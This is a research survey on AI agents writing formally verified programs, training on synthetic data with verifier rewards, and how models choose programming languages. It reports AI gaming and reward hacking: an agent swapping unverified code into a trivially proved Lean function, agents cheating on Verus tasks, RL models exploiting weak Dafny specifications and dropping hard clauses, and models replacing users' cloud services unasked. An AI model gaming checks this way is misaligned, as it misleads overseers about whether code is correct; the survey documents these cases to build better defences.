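A project can pass Lean's checks without proving that the code it runs is correct. While Vero was being developed, one agent defined a shortest-path function as whatever answer satisfies the specification, which made the proof trivial. It then used a Lean feature that runs different code in the function's place. Lean doesn't prove that the two agree. The substitute code matched the reference program's output on 20,440 graphs, so testing would not have exposed the trick. Ye and colleagues now reject any submission that uses this feature in its functions.

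Agents also cheated often in the Verus tests when they had no tool to check for cheating. Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of those tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 7%. When the agents had such a tool and were told to use it, every model's rate fell below 1.5%.

Vero's rules are strict enough to reject some honest work. In a text-encoding project, GPT-5.5 failed 28 of 53 specifications because it used a standard Lean command that relies on the compiler instead of the kernel. The statements were true, but Vero does not accept proofs that require trusting the compiler.

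Agents also helped find mistakes in the specifications. Ye and colleagues let them submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied program violated it. This exposed 38 faulty specifications in the 43 projects, which the researchers corrected before the final tests. One pair of specifications contradicted each other on how a function should treat the character `=`.

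People still had to decide what to specify. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a larger project in which AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a verifiable subset of the language Ada. The verifier proved 49,280 conditions. In one case, though, the proof was correct but nobody had specified the property that mattered.

### Compared with ordinary work on repositories

GPT-5.4 was among the six models in Sharma and colleagues' study that scored between 73 and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs in Python projects. With Codex, the same model proved Rocq theorems in 94.7% of tries. But the Rocq tasks state exactly what to prove, and the agent can check its proof before submitting it, while a bug report in plain English is often vague, and the agent can't see the tests used to grade its fix. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the model is better at Rocq than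 at Python.

Comparing bug fixes with Vero is just as misleading in the other direction, because fixing one bug in a working project is a much smaller job than writing all of a project's functions and proving dozens of specifications. GPT-5.5 solved 63% of Vero's projects in code-and-proof mode, which is below the older models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

Comparing Vero's two modes is more informative. GPT-5.5, the strongest agent, solved about as many projects when it had to write the functions as when it already had them. Its typical solution had 65 lines of program and more than 1,000 lines of proof, so writing ordinary code in Lean was not its main obstacle, even though Lean is a rare language.

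It is still unclear how much of the difficulty comes from proving itself and how much from the shortage of large verified projects to train on. A model trained on thousands of them might be better at choosing invariants and organising lemmas. Researchers could measure the total difficulty that verification adds by giving the same agents Vero's 30 Python-based projects and asking for working Python without proofs, with the same time limit and thorough hidden tests. Vero doesn't include that comparison.

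## Making up for scarce data with synthetic programs and verifier feedback

When people have written too few verified programs to train a model on, models can generate more programs. Researchers have done this for Dafny, F* and Verus since 2024, and small models trained on these programs often became several times better at short verification tasks. The gains on real projects are smaller, and fewer experiments have measured them.

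Verifiable languages suit this approach better than ordinary ones because the verifier filters out programs that don't meet their specifications, without anyone having to read the code. It also rejects some correct programs, which wastes work but doesn't put errors into the training set.

### The generate-and-verify loop

The methods differ in detail, but most are a version of this loop:

```
repeat:
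  1. propose a task, or take one from an existing collection
  2. have a model write a specification
  3. drop the specification if it is wrong or too weak
  4. have a model write a program and a proof
  5. run the verifier
       accepted: keep the result
       rejected: show the model the errors and retry, up to a limit
  6. remove duplicates, trivial items and anything in the test set
  7. train a model on what is left
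```

Some teams go through the loop once. Others use the newly trained model to generate the next batch, which can include tasks the previous model couldn't solve.

Failed attempts are also useful as training data. When a verifier rejects a model's proof and later accepts a revised version, the two versions and the error message together make an example of a repair, which public code rarely contains.

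The verifier can't do step 3 alone, but it can help if the task comes with tests. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche et al., 2025) turns each test into small theorems about the specification. For the method `Largest`, one test might have the input `[3, 9, 4]` and the answer 9. Dafny first checks that the specification allows 9. Then a model changes the answer, say to 10, and Dafny checks whether the specification allows that too. Without the `exists` postcondition, the specification is too weak. It allows 10 because 10 is at least as large as every element. The second check isn't conclusive, because Dafny may fail to prove that a wrong answer is allowed even when it is.

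### Starting from almost nothing in 2024

The first experiments used models that are now far out of date, but they showed how little data the loop needs to get going.

Poesia, Loughridge and Amin (2024) built *dafny-annotator*, a tool that adds missing hints to Dafny programs. A model proposes a hint, such as an invariant, and the tool tries it in every position Dafny's syntax allows. The tool keeps the first placement that Dafny can prove, then asks the model for another hint. To train the model, they took finished programs from DafnyBench, removed the last hint, and had the model predict it, then repeated this until no hints remained.

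The tool's test set was 83 programs that Dafny could not verify without hints. Training on human-written programs raised Code Llama 7B's success rate from 6% to 39.8%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 15.7% to 20.5% after training on half of the human-written programs, but stayed at 15.7% after training on all of them.

They then spent $10 on GPT-4o to create a synthetic dataset, DafnySynth. GPT-4o generated ideas for simple programs, such as one that checks whether a number is a perfect square, then wrote them in Dafny, added hints, and made small changes to produce more programs. This gave 699 programs that compiled. Dafny fully verified only 46 of them, but it accepted every hint in the rest, so the dataset still provided 923 distinct hints to learn from.

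Adding DafnySynth to the full human-written set raised the number of test programs Llama solved from 13 to 42 out of 83 (50.6%), an improvement too large to dismiss as luck. Code Llama's score stayed at 39.8%, however, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much synthetic data usually helps.

GitHub had fewer than 500 verified Verus files at the time. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) started instead from 45,395 small programs without specifications or proofs. Its system, SAFE, used GPT-4o to convert them into the parts of Rust that Verus supports, and succeeded for 21,398. Models then wrote specifications, followed by proofs.

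Even with a long prompt full of advice, GPT-4o needed a month of non-stop use to prove the first batch of just over a thousand functions. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller open model, DeepSeekCoder, on these proofs and used it to produce the next batch. After three rounds they had 9,706 verified functions and 10,486 repair examples.

Before training, DeepSeekCoder proved 9% of 139 test programs in one attempt. It proved 32% after the first round of training, 42% after the second and 43% after the third. Training ended there because the third round added only one percentage point. GPT-4o, with the long prompt, proved 26%. The trained DeepSeekCoder could also repair its own failed proofs, and it reached 70.5% with ten first attempts and ten repairs of each.

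Chen and colleagues deliberately kept some incomplete specifications, requiring only that each one allow at least 80% of the correct test answers and rule out at least 60% of altered ones. They reasoned that a complete specification would often be too hard for an early model to prove, while a very weak one would need no proof hints, so the model would learn nothing from it.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) got its tasks by translating 562 Dafny programs into Verus with Llama 3.1 70B. When a translation failed to verify, the system searched through a tree of revised versions. It scored each version by the share of functions that Verus accepted, minus penalties for errors and warnings, and revised higher-scoring versions more often.

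Aggarwal and colleagues also tried to catch bad specifications by having a model try to satisfy each translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepted the trivial program, the system discarded the translation. The system put successful translations and repairs into the prompt as examples rather than training a model on them. With these examples, Llama solved 33% of a Verus version of HumanEval. They describe this as the first method to solve any of these tasks when the model had to write both the program and the proof.

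### Larger datasets in 2025

F* has more human-written code than Verus, so human-written and synthetic data can be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues did this while training PoPilot, a 14-billion-parameter model. They gave GPT-4o-era models definitions from real F* projects, asked for new ones that would fit the same project, and kept those that F* accepted. They also collected failed proofs with their corrections. The test used 1,000 definitions from real projects and allowed five attempts and five repairs for each.

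| Training data | Solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.4% |
| 30,000 human-written definitions | 31.7% |
| The same, plus 30,000 generated definitions | 34.4% |
| The same, plus 30,000 repairs of mistakes made by models | 37.3% |
| The same, plus 30,000 repairs of artificial mistakes | 38.7% |
| The same, plus 180,000 short coding tasks (PoPilot) | 39.4% |

Human-written code accounts for about half of the total gain, and the additions to it account for the rest. Zhang and colleagues also made artificial errors by deleting or altering parts of correct proofs. When they used these without the models' own mistakes, the score fell slightly, from 34.4% to 33.4%, so real mistakes evidently look different from artificial ones.

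In a separate test on 2,000 short synthetic F* tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on F* solved 48% on the first attempt. A second model of the same size, whose training set also included Lean proofs, general programming tasks and bug fixes, solved 58%. This supports the idea that skill carries over between languages, though the second model also had more training data.

Bakšys and colleagues created 2,751 verified Dafny programs from Python solutions to programming-contest problems. They turned each program into several exercises, such as writing the specification from the English description, writing the code from the specification, and restoring deleted hints. The full training set has 19,385 examples, more than a third of which are repairs of failed attempts.

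Training Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, which had little ability in Dafny, raised its single-attempt score on DafnyBench from 31.8% to 55.8%. The improvement is larger than it looks because Dafny verifies 26.9% of the benchmark's programs without any hints, so the untrained model contributed only about five percentage points.

| Study | Language and model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poesia and colleagues, 2024 | Dafny, Llama 3.1 8B | 83 DafnyBench programs | 15.7% | 50.6% |
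| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Verus, DeepSeekCoder 33B | 139 small programs, one attempt | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | F*, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,000 project definitions, ten attempts | 24.4% | 39.4% |
| Bakšys and colleagues, 2025 | Dafny, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | DafnyBench, ten attempts | 32.4% | 56.9% |
| Bakšys and colleagues, 2025 | Dafny, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 178 programs from English, five attempts | 15.8% | 65.8% |

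The gains for dafny-annotator and PoPilot come partly from human-written training data. Still, comparing the same model before and after training tests the scarcity argument fairly directly. The shortage of text clearly limited small models that had little training in these languages.

### Using the verifier as a reward

All these methods train a model to imitate good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts, which the verifier can score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

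A popular method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group)
            / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Training makes an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Here are three groups of four attempts:

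| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 for all |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.14 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

In the first group, the verifier accepted one attempt, so the model learns from it. In the second, every attempt failed, so the model learns nothing, as it would if every attempt had succeeded. In the third, failed attempts can earn partial credit, so the model can learn from the better ones.

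Max Tan's 2026 thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, calculates how often a group is useful when the only rewards are 0 and 1. If each of *K* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting both successes and failures is:

```
1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K
```

If a model attempts a task eight times, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 99% when it solves the task half the time, but only 8% when it solves it once in a hundred tries. In a set of a thousand tasks, therefore, far fewer than a thousand may teach the model anything, and which ones do will change as the model improves.

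#### Full marks for returning zero

Tan's first experiment appeared to succeed. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 Dafny programming problems from the collection that Bursuc and colleagues had assembled. Programs earned 1 point if they verified and 0.1 if they only compiled. On held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

Tan then looked at some of the accepted programs. One problem was about packing cowbells into boxes, but its only postcondition was that the answer is not negative, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that calculated the remaining area of a farm, and the model called it. The model hadn't altered either specification and Dafny correctly accepted both programs, so the fault was in the tasks.

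To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny problems and kept the 1,149 it judged faithful to the English description, reasonably free of leaked answers and not trivial. This made the reward more reliable, but the 7-billion-parameter model earned it much less often. Its average reward was 0.003 before training, peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

A third experiment used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and gave it Dafny's errors and up to three retries. The share of problems it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. That 5.4% is a fairer baseline than the one the thesis uses, 9.7% from the previous experiment, because the model, the number of attempts and the scoring method all changed between the two experiments.

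The extra attempts contributed little directly. In the logs from held-out problems, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. After a failure during training, the model often submitted an almost empty program instead of fixing the proof. It had become better at writing Dafny but had barely learned to use the error messages.

#### Teaching a model to write strong specifications

The risk of reward hacking is greater when the model writes the specification itself. *Re:Form* has a model add a specification to a Dafny program that lacks one. When the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified, the model left out the difficult clauses. More of its specifications passed, but they became less informative.

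The researchers therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks two implications:

```
reference precondition  ⇒  new precondition
reference precondition  ⇒  (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)
```

The first means the new specification covers every input the reference covers. The second means it guarantees at least as much about the result. For `Largest`, a specification with only the `forall` postcondition would fail the second check, because the `forall` postcondition doesn't imply the `exists` postcondition.

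This reward stopped the decline in quality. Some of the new specifications contained correct postconditions that the model had not produced in 128 tries before reinforcement learning. But the reward depends on good references, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written these without a person checking each one.

The researchers also built a harder test from 300 programs in which several functions call each other. After reinforcement learning, their best model wrote specifications that Dafny accepted for 14.0% of these programs, compared with 8.3% after imitation training alone and 2.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

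Weak specifications also harm imitation training. Chen and colleagues repeated their last training round with proofs of randomly chosen specifications, including ones that had failed their checks. The model then proved 30% of the test programs instead of 43%, which was worse than before that round. When Bakšys and colleagues left out the specification checks, the score on writing programs from English descriptions fell from 65.8% to 58.4%. The score on DafnyBench, where the specifications are already given, hardly changed.

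#### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

The strongest results so far come from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its reward uses both the verifier's verdict and its list of errors. A verifier breaks a proof into obligations, such as each postcondition or the requirement that every array access stays in bounds, and reports which ones it couldn't prove. The reward gives credit for the share of obligations proved, with the most weight on postconditions when the model has to write the program.

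Consider the faulty function that starts from 0, translated into Dafny with suitable invariants. It meets one of the two postconditions and stays inside the array. If postconditions have weight 1 and array safety has weight 0.5, and nothing else counts, its credit is:

```
(1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67
```

That is a generous score for a wrong program, so a fully verified one gets 2 extra points. A program that changes the specification loses 1 point and can't get the bonus. One that makes the verifier assume what it should prove loses 3 points. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, which is worse than any honest attempt but better than bypassing the proof this way. The list of obligations is fixed before the model starts, so the model can't earn points by adding easy ones.

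They also trained a separate model only to write proof hints. While the main model practised writing programs, this helper rewrote the hints in each submission, and the better of the two versions determined the reward. A correct program could therefore earn the full reward even if the main model had not finished its proof.

The table shows how different kinds of training affected a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on DafnyBench programs held out from training.

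| Training | Adding hints to a given program | Writing the program and hints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward only for full verification | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit hardly mattered for adding hints but made a large difference for whole programs. The helper accounts for about five points of the 27-point gain from training on whole programs, since the model reached 88.7% without it. These scores are somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues picked the best version of each trained model by its score on the same held-out programs. But they did so for all three kinds of training, so the comparison between them is still fair.

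Imitation made this model worse, although it had helped the older ones a great deal. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because a finished proof doesn't show what to try next when an attempt fails. Another likely reason is that the newer model was already fairly good at writing Dafny, so examples of correct syntax helped it less.

Reinforcement learning can also help with rare languages that have no verifier. *Agnostics* (2025) applies it with a single training environment meant to work for any programming language. But without a verifier, the reward usually has to come from running programs on tests, and the faulty Python function would have passed those.

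### From exercises to real projects

Generated programs tend to be short and alike. Bakšys and colleagues' pipeline succeeded more than twice as often on easy contest problems as on the hardest, so the resulting training set leans towards easy ones. A post on the Dafny blog reports that most successful changes in DafnySynth only added new code, such as a method at the end of the file. Zhang and colleagues found that their method generated simple F* definitions well but struggled with long ones.

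More training data of the same kind would not necessarily help with large systems, whose proofs depend less on loop invariants and more on long chains of lemmas. PoPilot's score rose by 15 percentage points on a test that used definitions from real F* projects, but its training data came from the same collection of projects. The model also received the surrounding definitions and a selection of lemmas likely to be useful, which an agent working on an unfamiliar project would have to find itself.

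Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that training on one language helps a model with an unfamiliar one. After training on Dafny, their model solved 37% of a set of short Verus tasks that required both a program and a proof, up from 17%. When it only had to add proof hints to finished Verus programs, its success rate rose from 9.5% to 13.1%. Some of what it learned evidently carried over, but much less of its skill in writing proofs did.

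They also tried real bugs in Python projects. For each bug, the model had to write a small Python program with the correct behaviour, prove it with the verifier Nagini, and then fix the project itself. When the model trained with the helper, the share of bugs it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, as measured by the projects' own tests. Without the helper, the share rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend during training.

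The proof covers only the small program, so a fully verified answer can still come with a faulty fix. Because the reward in this experiment also included hidden tests of the fix, the improvement can't show how much practice writing proofs contributed to better repairs of ordinary code.

None of these studies trained a model on thousands of complete verified projects. Generating those projects would require models that can design definitions and break a large proof into lemmas, the same skills the training data is meant to teach. Agents can now complete some whole projects in Lean, so their successful runs could serve as initial training data.

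### Are specialised small models still useful?

Specialised models have repeatedly outperformed the general models of their time, then fallen behind newer general models. With one attempt each, the model trained by Bakšys and colleagues did better on DafnyBench than Claude 3 Opus had in 2024. By the time they published, Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 89%, compared with their model's 57%.

The model that Ma and colleagues trained is more competitive. Under the same conditions it was about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at writing verified Dafny programs, and still well behind both Claude models at adding hints:

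| Model | Writing the program and hints | Adding hints to a given program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 35 billion parameters, after training | 93.5% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.6% | 95.4% |

Both Claude models are already old, and even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 can now write short Lean proofs cheaply. A developer who can send code to a commercial service has little reason to train a specialised model for short proofs.

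The case for small models is stronger for companies that must keep their code on their own machines. A small model can also assist a larger one. PoPilot repaired more of GPT-4o's failed F* proofs than GPT-4o did, and the helper trained by Ma and colleagues finished proofs for programs that the main model had written correctly. It is unknown whether such a helper would still improve the results of the strongest current models.

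Synthetic programs and verifier feedback may matter most in training general-purpose models. The developers of those models could have used both, though outsiders can't check. They certainly could afford to, since short proofs now cost so little to generate. Good specifications and large projects remain harder to produce.

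## Which language an assistant picks when the developer does not say

Training a model to write good Dafny doesn't make it suggest Dafny to someone who never mentions it. An assistant can influence the choice of language by recommending one when a developer asks for advice, by choosing one when the request names none, or by switching from the language requested to another. These behaviours don't always match. A model may recommend C++ for a project and then write it in Python.

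### What eight older models wrote and recommended

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models up to 200 tasks from each of six public collections, excluding every task that named a language. Each model answered each task three times.

Each of the eight models answered 90 to 97% of the tasks in Python at least once. Java came second for every model, at 2 to 10%. However, the two Claude models used Java more often than Python on a collection of tasks taken from comments in Java code, even though the tasks didn't mention Java. The other six models still used Python most on these tasks.

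Python is a sensible choice for short exercises, so Twist and colleagues also asked the models for the initial code for five projects they considered poorly suited to it: a web server for many simultaneous requests, a cross-platform graphical application, a low-latency trading platform, a library for parallel processing and a command-line tool for system-level programming. Each model answered 100 times per project.

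Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and JavaScript in 8. No model used Rust in any of the 4,000 answers, even though Rust programs are fast.

Some of these choices are easy to defend, since many web servers run on JavaScript and Python may be adequate for a command-line tool. The trading platform is the clearest mismatch, because low latency was part of the request. Seven of the eight models wrote it mostly in Python, and five of those used Python every time. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly used Java.

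In separate sessions, Twist and colleagues asked the same models to rank the best languages for each project. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models ranked C++ first and the other ranked Rust first, while none ranked Python higher than third. The models could evidently identify which languages suited a project, but they didn't use that ability when they wrote the code.

To measure this mismatch, Twist and colleagues ranked the languages for each model and project in two ways, by their average position in three lists of recommendations and by how often the model used them. They compared the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of languages. A pair agrees if the same language is ahead in both rankings, and disagrees if the order is reversed:

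```
tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs)
      / √(untied pairs in ranking 1 × untied pairs in ranking 2)
```

Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. For the web server, GPT-4o-mini recommended twelve languages, with Go first, JavaScript third and Python eighth. It then used JavaScript in 73% of its answers, Python in 28% and Go in 2%, with some answers using more than one language. The nine languages it never used tie for last place. Of the 66 pairs, 22 agree, 8 disagree and 36 are ties in the usage ranking:

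```
tau = (22 − 8) / √(66 × 30) = 0.31
```

With so few languages in use, a value of 0.31 could easily be due to chance. None of the 40 comparisons was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of inconsistency because the test is unlikely to detect agreement when a model uses only one or two languages. A more informative result is that a model's top recommendation was also the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

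Twist and colleagues published the final version of their study in July 2026, but the models they tested date from November 2022 to November 2024. Current models usually reason before they answer, and one of the study's smaller experiments suggests that this could change the result. Two of the models had to list the best languages for the project and use that list to choose one before writing any code. The table shows the most-used language with and without this instruction.

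| Project | GPT-4o-mini, plain request | GPT-4o-mini, list first | Qwen 2.5 Coder, plain request | Qwen 2.5 Coder, list first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | JavaScript, 73% | Go, 98% | Python, 100% | Go, 92% |
| Graphical application | JavaScript, 72% | JavaScript, 96% | Dart, 100% | Dart, 89% |
| Trading platform | Python, 100% | C++, 100% | Python, 100% | C++, 96% |
| Parallel library | Python, 99% | Rust, 61% | C++, 100% | C++, 66% |
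| System-level tool | Python, 81% | C, 100% | C, 100% | C, 100% |

With the extra instruction, Python was no longer the most common choice in any project, and Rust appeared for the first time. One sentence was enough to override these two models' default to Python. A model that reasons about the language without being told to might not default to Python at all, but this experiment didn't include one.

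### Newer models with a free choice

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on a much larger task. Each model, working as an agent, received a compiled program and its documentation but no source code, and had to rebuild the program in a language of its choice. Each of the nine models attempted 200 programs, for a total of 1,800 attempts.

The models used Python most often, in 36% of the attempts, although none of the original programs was written mainly in it. They used Rust in 25%, Go in 20%, C or C++ in 13% and shell scripts in 6%. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), 107 of the originals are in Rust, 46 in Go, 45 in C or C++, and one each in Java and Haskell.

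The models differed enormously:

| Model | Attempts in Python |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% |

Both Opus models favoured Rust and Go. This result probably overstates how often they would choose Rust for a new project, because half of all attempts used the same language as the original program. Many of the programs are famous, so the models may have recognised them and remembered what they were written in. When Yang and colleagues banned the original language, Python's share rose from 36% to 51%.

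Twist and colleagues found that models almost always defaulted to Python. Python is still a common fallback, but that finding no longer holds for every leading model. The difference may come partly from the task, since an agent rebuilding a whole program has more reason to consider the choice of language than a chatbot writing a first draft.

The five language groups add up to 100%, so few if any attempts used a formally verifiable language. That is weak evidence about steering, because the task didn't call for a proof. The agents also had no internet access, so they couldn't have downloaded Lean or Dafny if it wasn't already installed.

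### Drifting away from the requested language

*Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models used the programming language they were supposed to. Eight were open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Mini. In one example, the prompt contains the start of a Java class and asks for "a java function", but a version of Code Llama answers in Python.

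In the main test, which covered 13 languages, the share of answers in the right language ranged from 74% for StarCoder2 to 98% for Qwen2.5. Python was the most common wrong language for five models, Java for four and JavaScript for one. Some answers drifted to a similar language, such as from C# to Java. Programs in the wrong language usually had valid syntax, but they failed tests more often than programs in the right language.

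It is unclear how plainly these prompts named the language, because Moumoula and colleagues describe the instructions as explicit but also blame the drift on a lack of explicit cues. On another set of prompts that did name the language, seven of the ten models used the right one more than 99% of the time. StarCoder2 was the worst, at 93%. When the task was to translate code between languages, every model scored above 98%.

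Drift was worse in quantized models, which store their numbers at lower precision to fit on smaller machines. When prompts named the language, quantization reduced StarCoder2's score from 93% to 69%. People who run small models on their own computers therefore have the most reason to watch for drift.

Drift is probably a minor problem for current leading models. The models in *ProgramBench* almost always complied with the ban on the original language. The strongest agents that Sharma and colleagues tested often worked in Python along the way, but they still delivered Brainfuck programs. Drift is also easy to catch in a verifiable language. Dafny, for example, immediately rejects a Python file.

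### Why Python is the default

The large amount of Python in training data can't be the only explanation for the models' preference for it. The training set built from The Stack v2 has about as much Java as Python, yet the models that Twist and colleagues tested used Java far less. Twist and colleagues point out that Python only became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, and they suspect that model developers favour Python when selecting training data or tuning the model afterwards.

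A model doesn't have to use languages in the same proportions as its training data. If it always picks the likeliest option, a language with a narrow lead will win every time. But this doesn't fully explain the results either, because GPT-4o-mini still wrote the trading platform in Python every time at a temperature of 1, where a model samples according to its own probabilities. Those probabilities must have strongly favored Python, and it seems very unlikely that people write low-latency trading systems almost exclusively in Python.

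Benchmarks may have contributed. Researchers most often test models' programming in Python, according to *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, so a company that wants high scores has a reason to train heavily on it. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also suggests that AI companies' choices matter, since both models had to rebuild the same programs. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to the mix of training data and to instruction tuning, but outsiders can't separate the two.

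Hidden instructions in the products are a less likely cause. In *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack*, Ong describes the published system prompts of Claude Code and Codex (the standing instructions each product gives its model) as minimal and neutral.

Python may also be a reasonable guess at what users want. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. When the first message named no language, Python made up just over a third of the code in the replies, followed by Bash, C++, HTML and JavaScript. This is far below the 90 to 97% that Twist and colleagues found, probably because real requests contain more clues about which language is needed, as when someone asks for a web page and gets HTML. When users later asked for a language that hadn't yet come up in the conversation, they most often asked for Python,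 followed by C++, C and Java.

Python is often the right default. Someone who wants to rename a folder of photos needs a short script that runs on their computer, and a proof would add work for little benefit. Twist and colleagues also mention Python's readability and its mature libraries, which make it good for prototypes.

A language that looks more suitable doesn't always produce a better program. When Yang and colleagues banned the original language, the two Opus models did worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. Defaulting to Python harms users who need something it doesn't provide, such as low latency or a guarantee of correctness, and don't know to ask for another language.

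### What changes the choice

Naming a language is the most reliable way to get it. Stating a requirement is much less reliable, at least with older models, as the Python trading platforms show. Telling the model to consider which language to use before writing code worked far better.

Existing code has a strong influence too. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "how do i deploy this?", in four small projects. For testing, it always chose pytest in the Python project and usually chose Vitest in the JavaScript and TypeScript projects. For deployment, it always chose the hosting service Vercel for both web applications, but chose Railway, another hosting service, in 82% of the answers for the Python project. Rewording a request usually left the choice unchanged.

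This experiment measured which tools agents chose, not which languages, and some results were inevitable because pytest only works with Python. It still suggests that an agent in a Dafny project would probably continue in Dafny, and that an agent in a Python project would probably add more Python, even for the one component that deserves a proof.

Models don't always keep the choices already made in existing code. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reports that *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found models sometimes replace the cloud service in a user's code with another one without being asked.

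A team can also write its preference into a project instruction file, which a coding agent reads as part of its instructions. Codex, for example, combines every file called `AGENTS.md` between the project's top folder and the one it is working in, as *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports. Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, loads such files from subfolders when it needs them. A file for a payments component might contain:

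```
- Write new modules in Dafny.
- Give every public method postconditions that determine its result.
- Run the verifier before you finish, and do not use `assume`.
```

With a file like this, developers don't have to ask for Dafny each time, and colleagues who know nothing about verification get Dafny code too. A strong model should usually comply because the file names the language. This is an inference from how well models follow ordinary requests, and comparing language choices with and without such a file would be better evidence.

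### How to test for steering directly

None of these studies included a task where the developer wanted a proof, so they can't show whether assistants steer people away from Lean or Dafny.

A direct test would vary how clearly the request calls for a proof. For the function that returns the largest element of a list, the wording could change like this:

| Added to the request | What an ordinary Python answer would mean |
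|---|---|
| Nothing | The model made a reasonable guess |
| "The result sets the dose on a medical pump." | The model didn't treat high stakes as a reason for a proof |
| "I need a guarantee that it is right for every list." | The model steered the user away from verification |
| "Include a proof that a machine can check." | The model ignored the request |
| "Write it in Dafny." | The model drifted from the requested language |

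The 77 algorithms in *AlgoVeri* would make good tasks because they already have matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Researchers could run each of the five wordings in an empty project, a Python project and a Dafny project, which makes 1,155 requests per model. They would have to install all the languages and verifiers, so that a model couldn't reject Lean just because it was missing. They would also have to ask for advice in separate sessions, because listing languages first changes what a model writes.

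The scoring should depend on what the verifier accepts, not just on the name of the language. A Rust program with a Verus proof or a Python program with a Nagini proof would satisfy a request for a guarantee, but a Dafny program with no postconditions would not.

This would measure what models do, but developers can overrule an assistant. A second experiment could recruit developers who know a verifiable language, randomly give half of them an assistant, and compare the languages they choose for the same tasks. If those with an assistant used Dafny, Lean or Verus less often, and didn't prove their code correct another way, that would be direct evidence of steering. Repeating the test on the same model with and without extra Dafny training would show whether scarce data is the cause.

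A model might use Python for ordinary requests but switch to Dafny or Lean when a developer asks for a guarantee. Its default would then do little harm to developers who know such guarantees exist, but everyone else would still get Python.

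## Whether developers' language choices have shifted

Developers have moved towards stricter languages since assistants spread, but the large surveys can't show whether they have moved towards or away from formally verifiable ones. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types, became the most-used language on GitHub in August 2025, and Rust has been gaining popularity for years. Both trends began before assistants, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed.

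### The record so far

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Coding agents, which spread later, wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

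GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), a yearly report on activity at the site, ranks languages by how many people contributed code in them. Its growth figures imply these totals:

| Language | Contributors, August 2024 | Contributors, August 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 1.58 million | 2.64 million | 67% |
| Python | 1.74 million | 2.59 million | 49% |
| JavaScript | 1.72 million | 2.15 million | 25% |
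| Java | 0.84 million | 1.02 million | 21% |
| C# | 0.62 million | 0.75 million | 22% |

TypeScript led Python by only about 42,000 people. It came third in new repositories, with 5.4 million over the year, compared with about 9.3 million each for JavaScript and Python.

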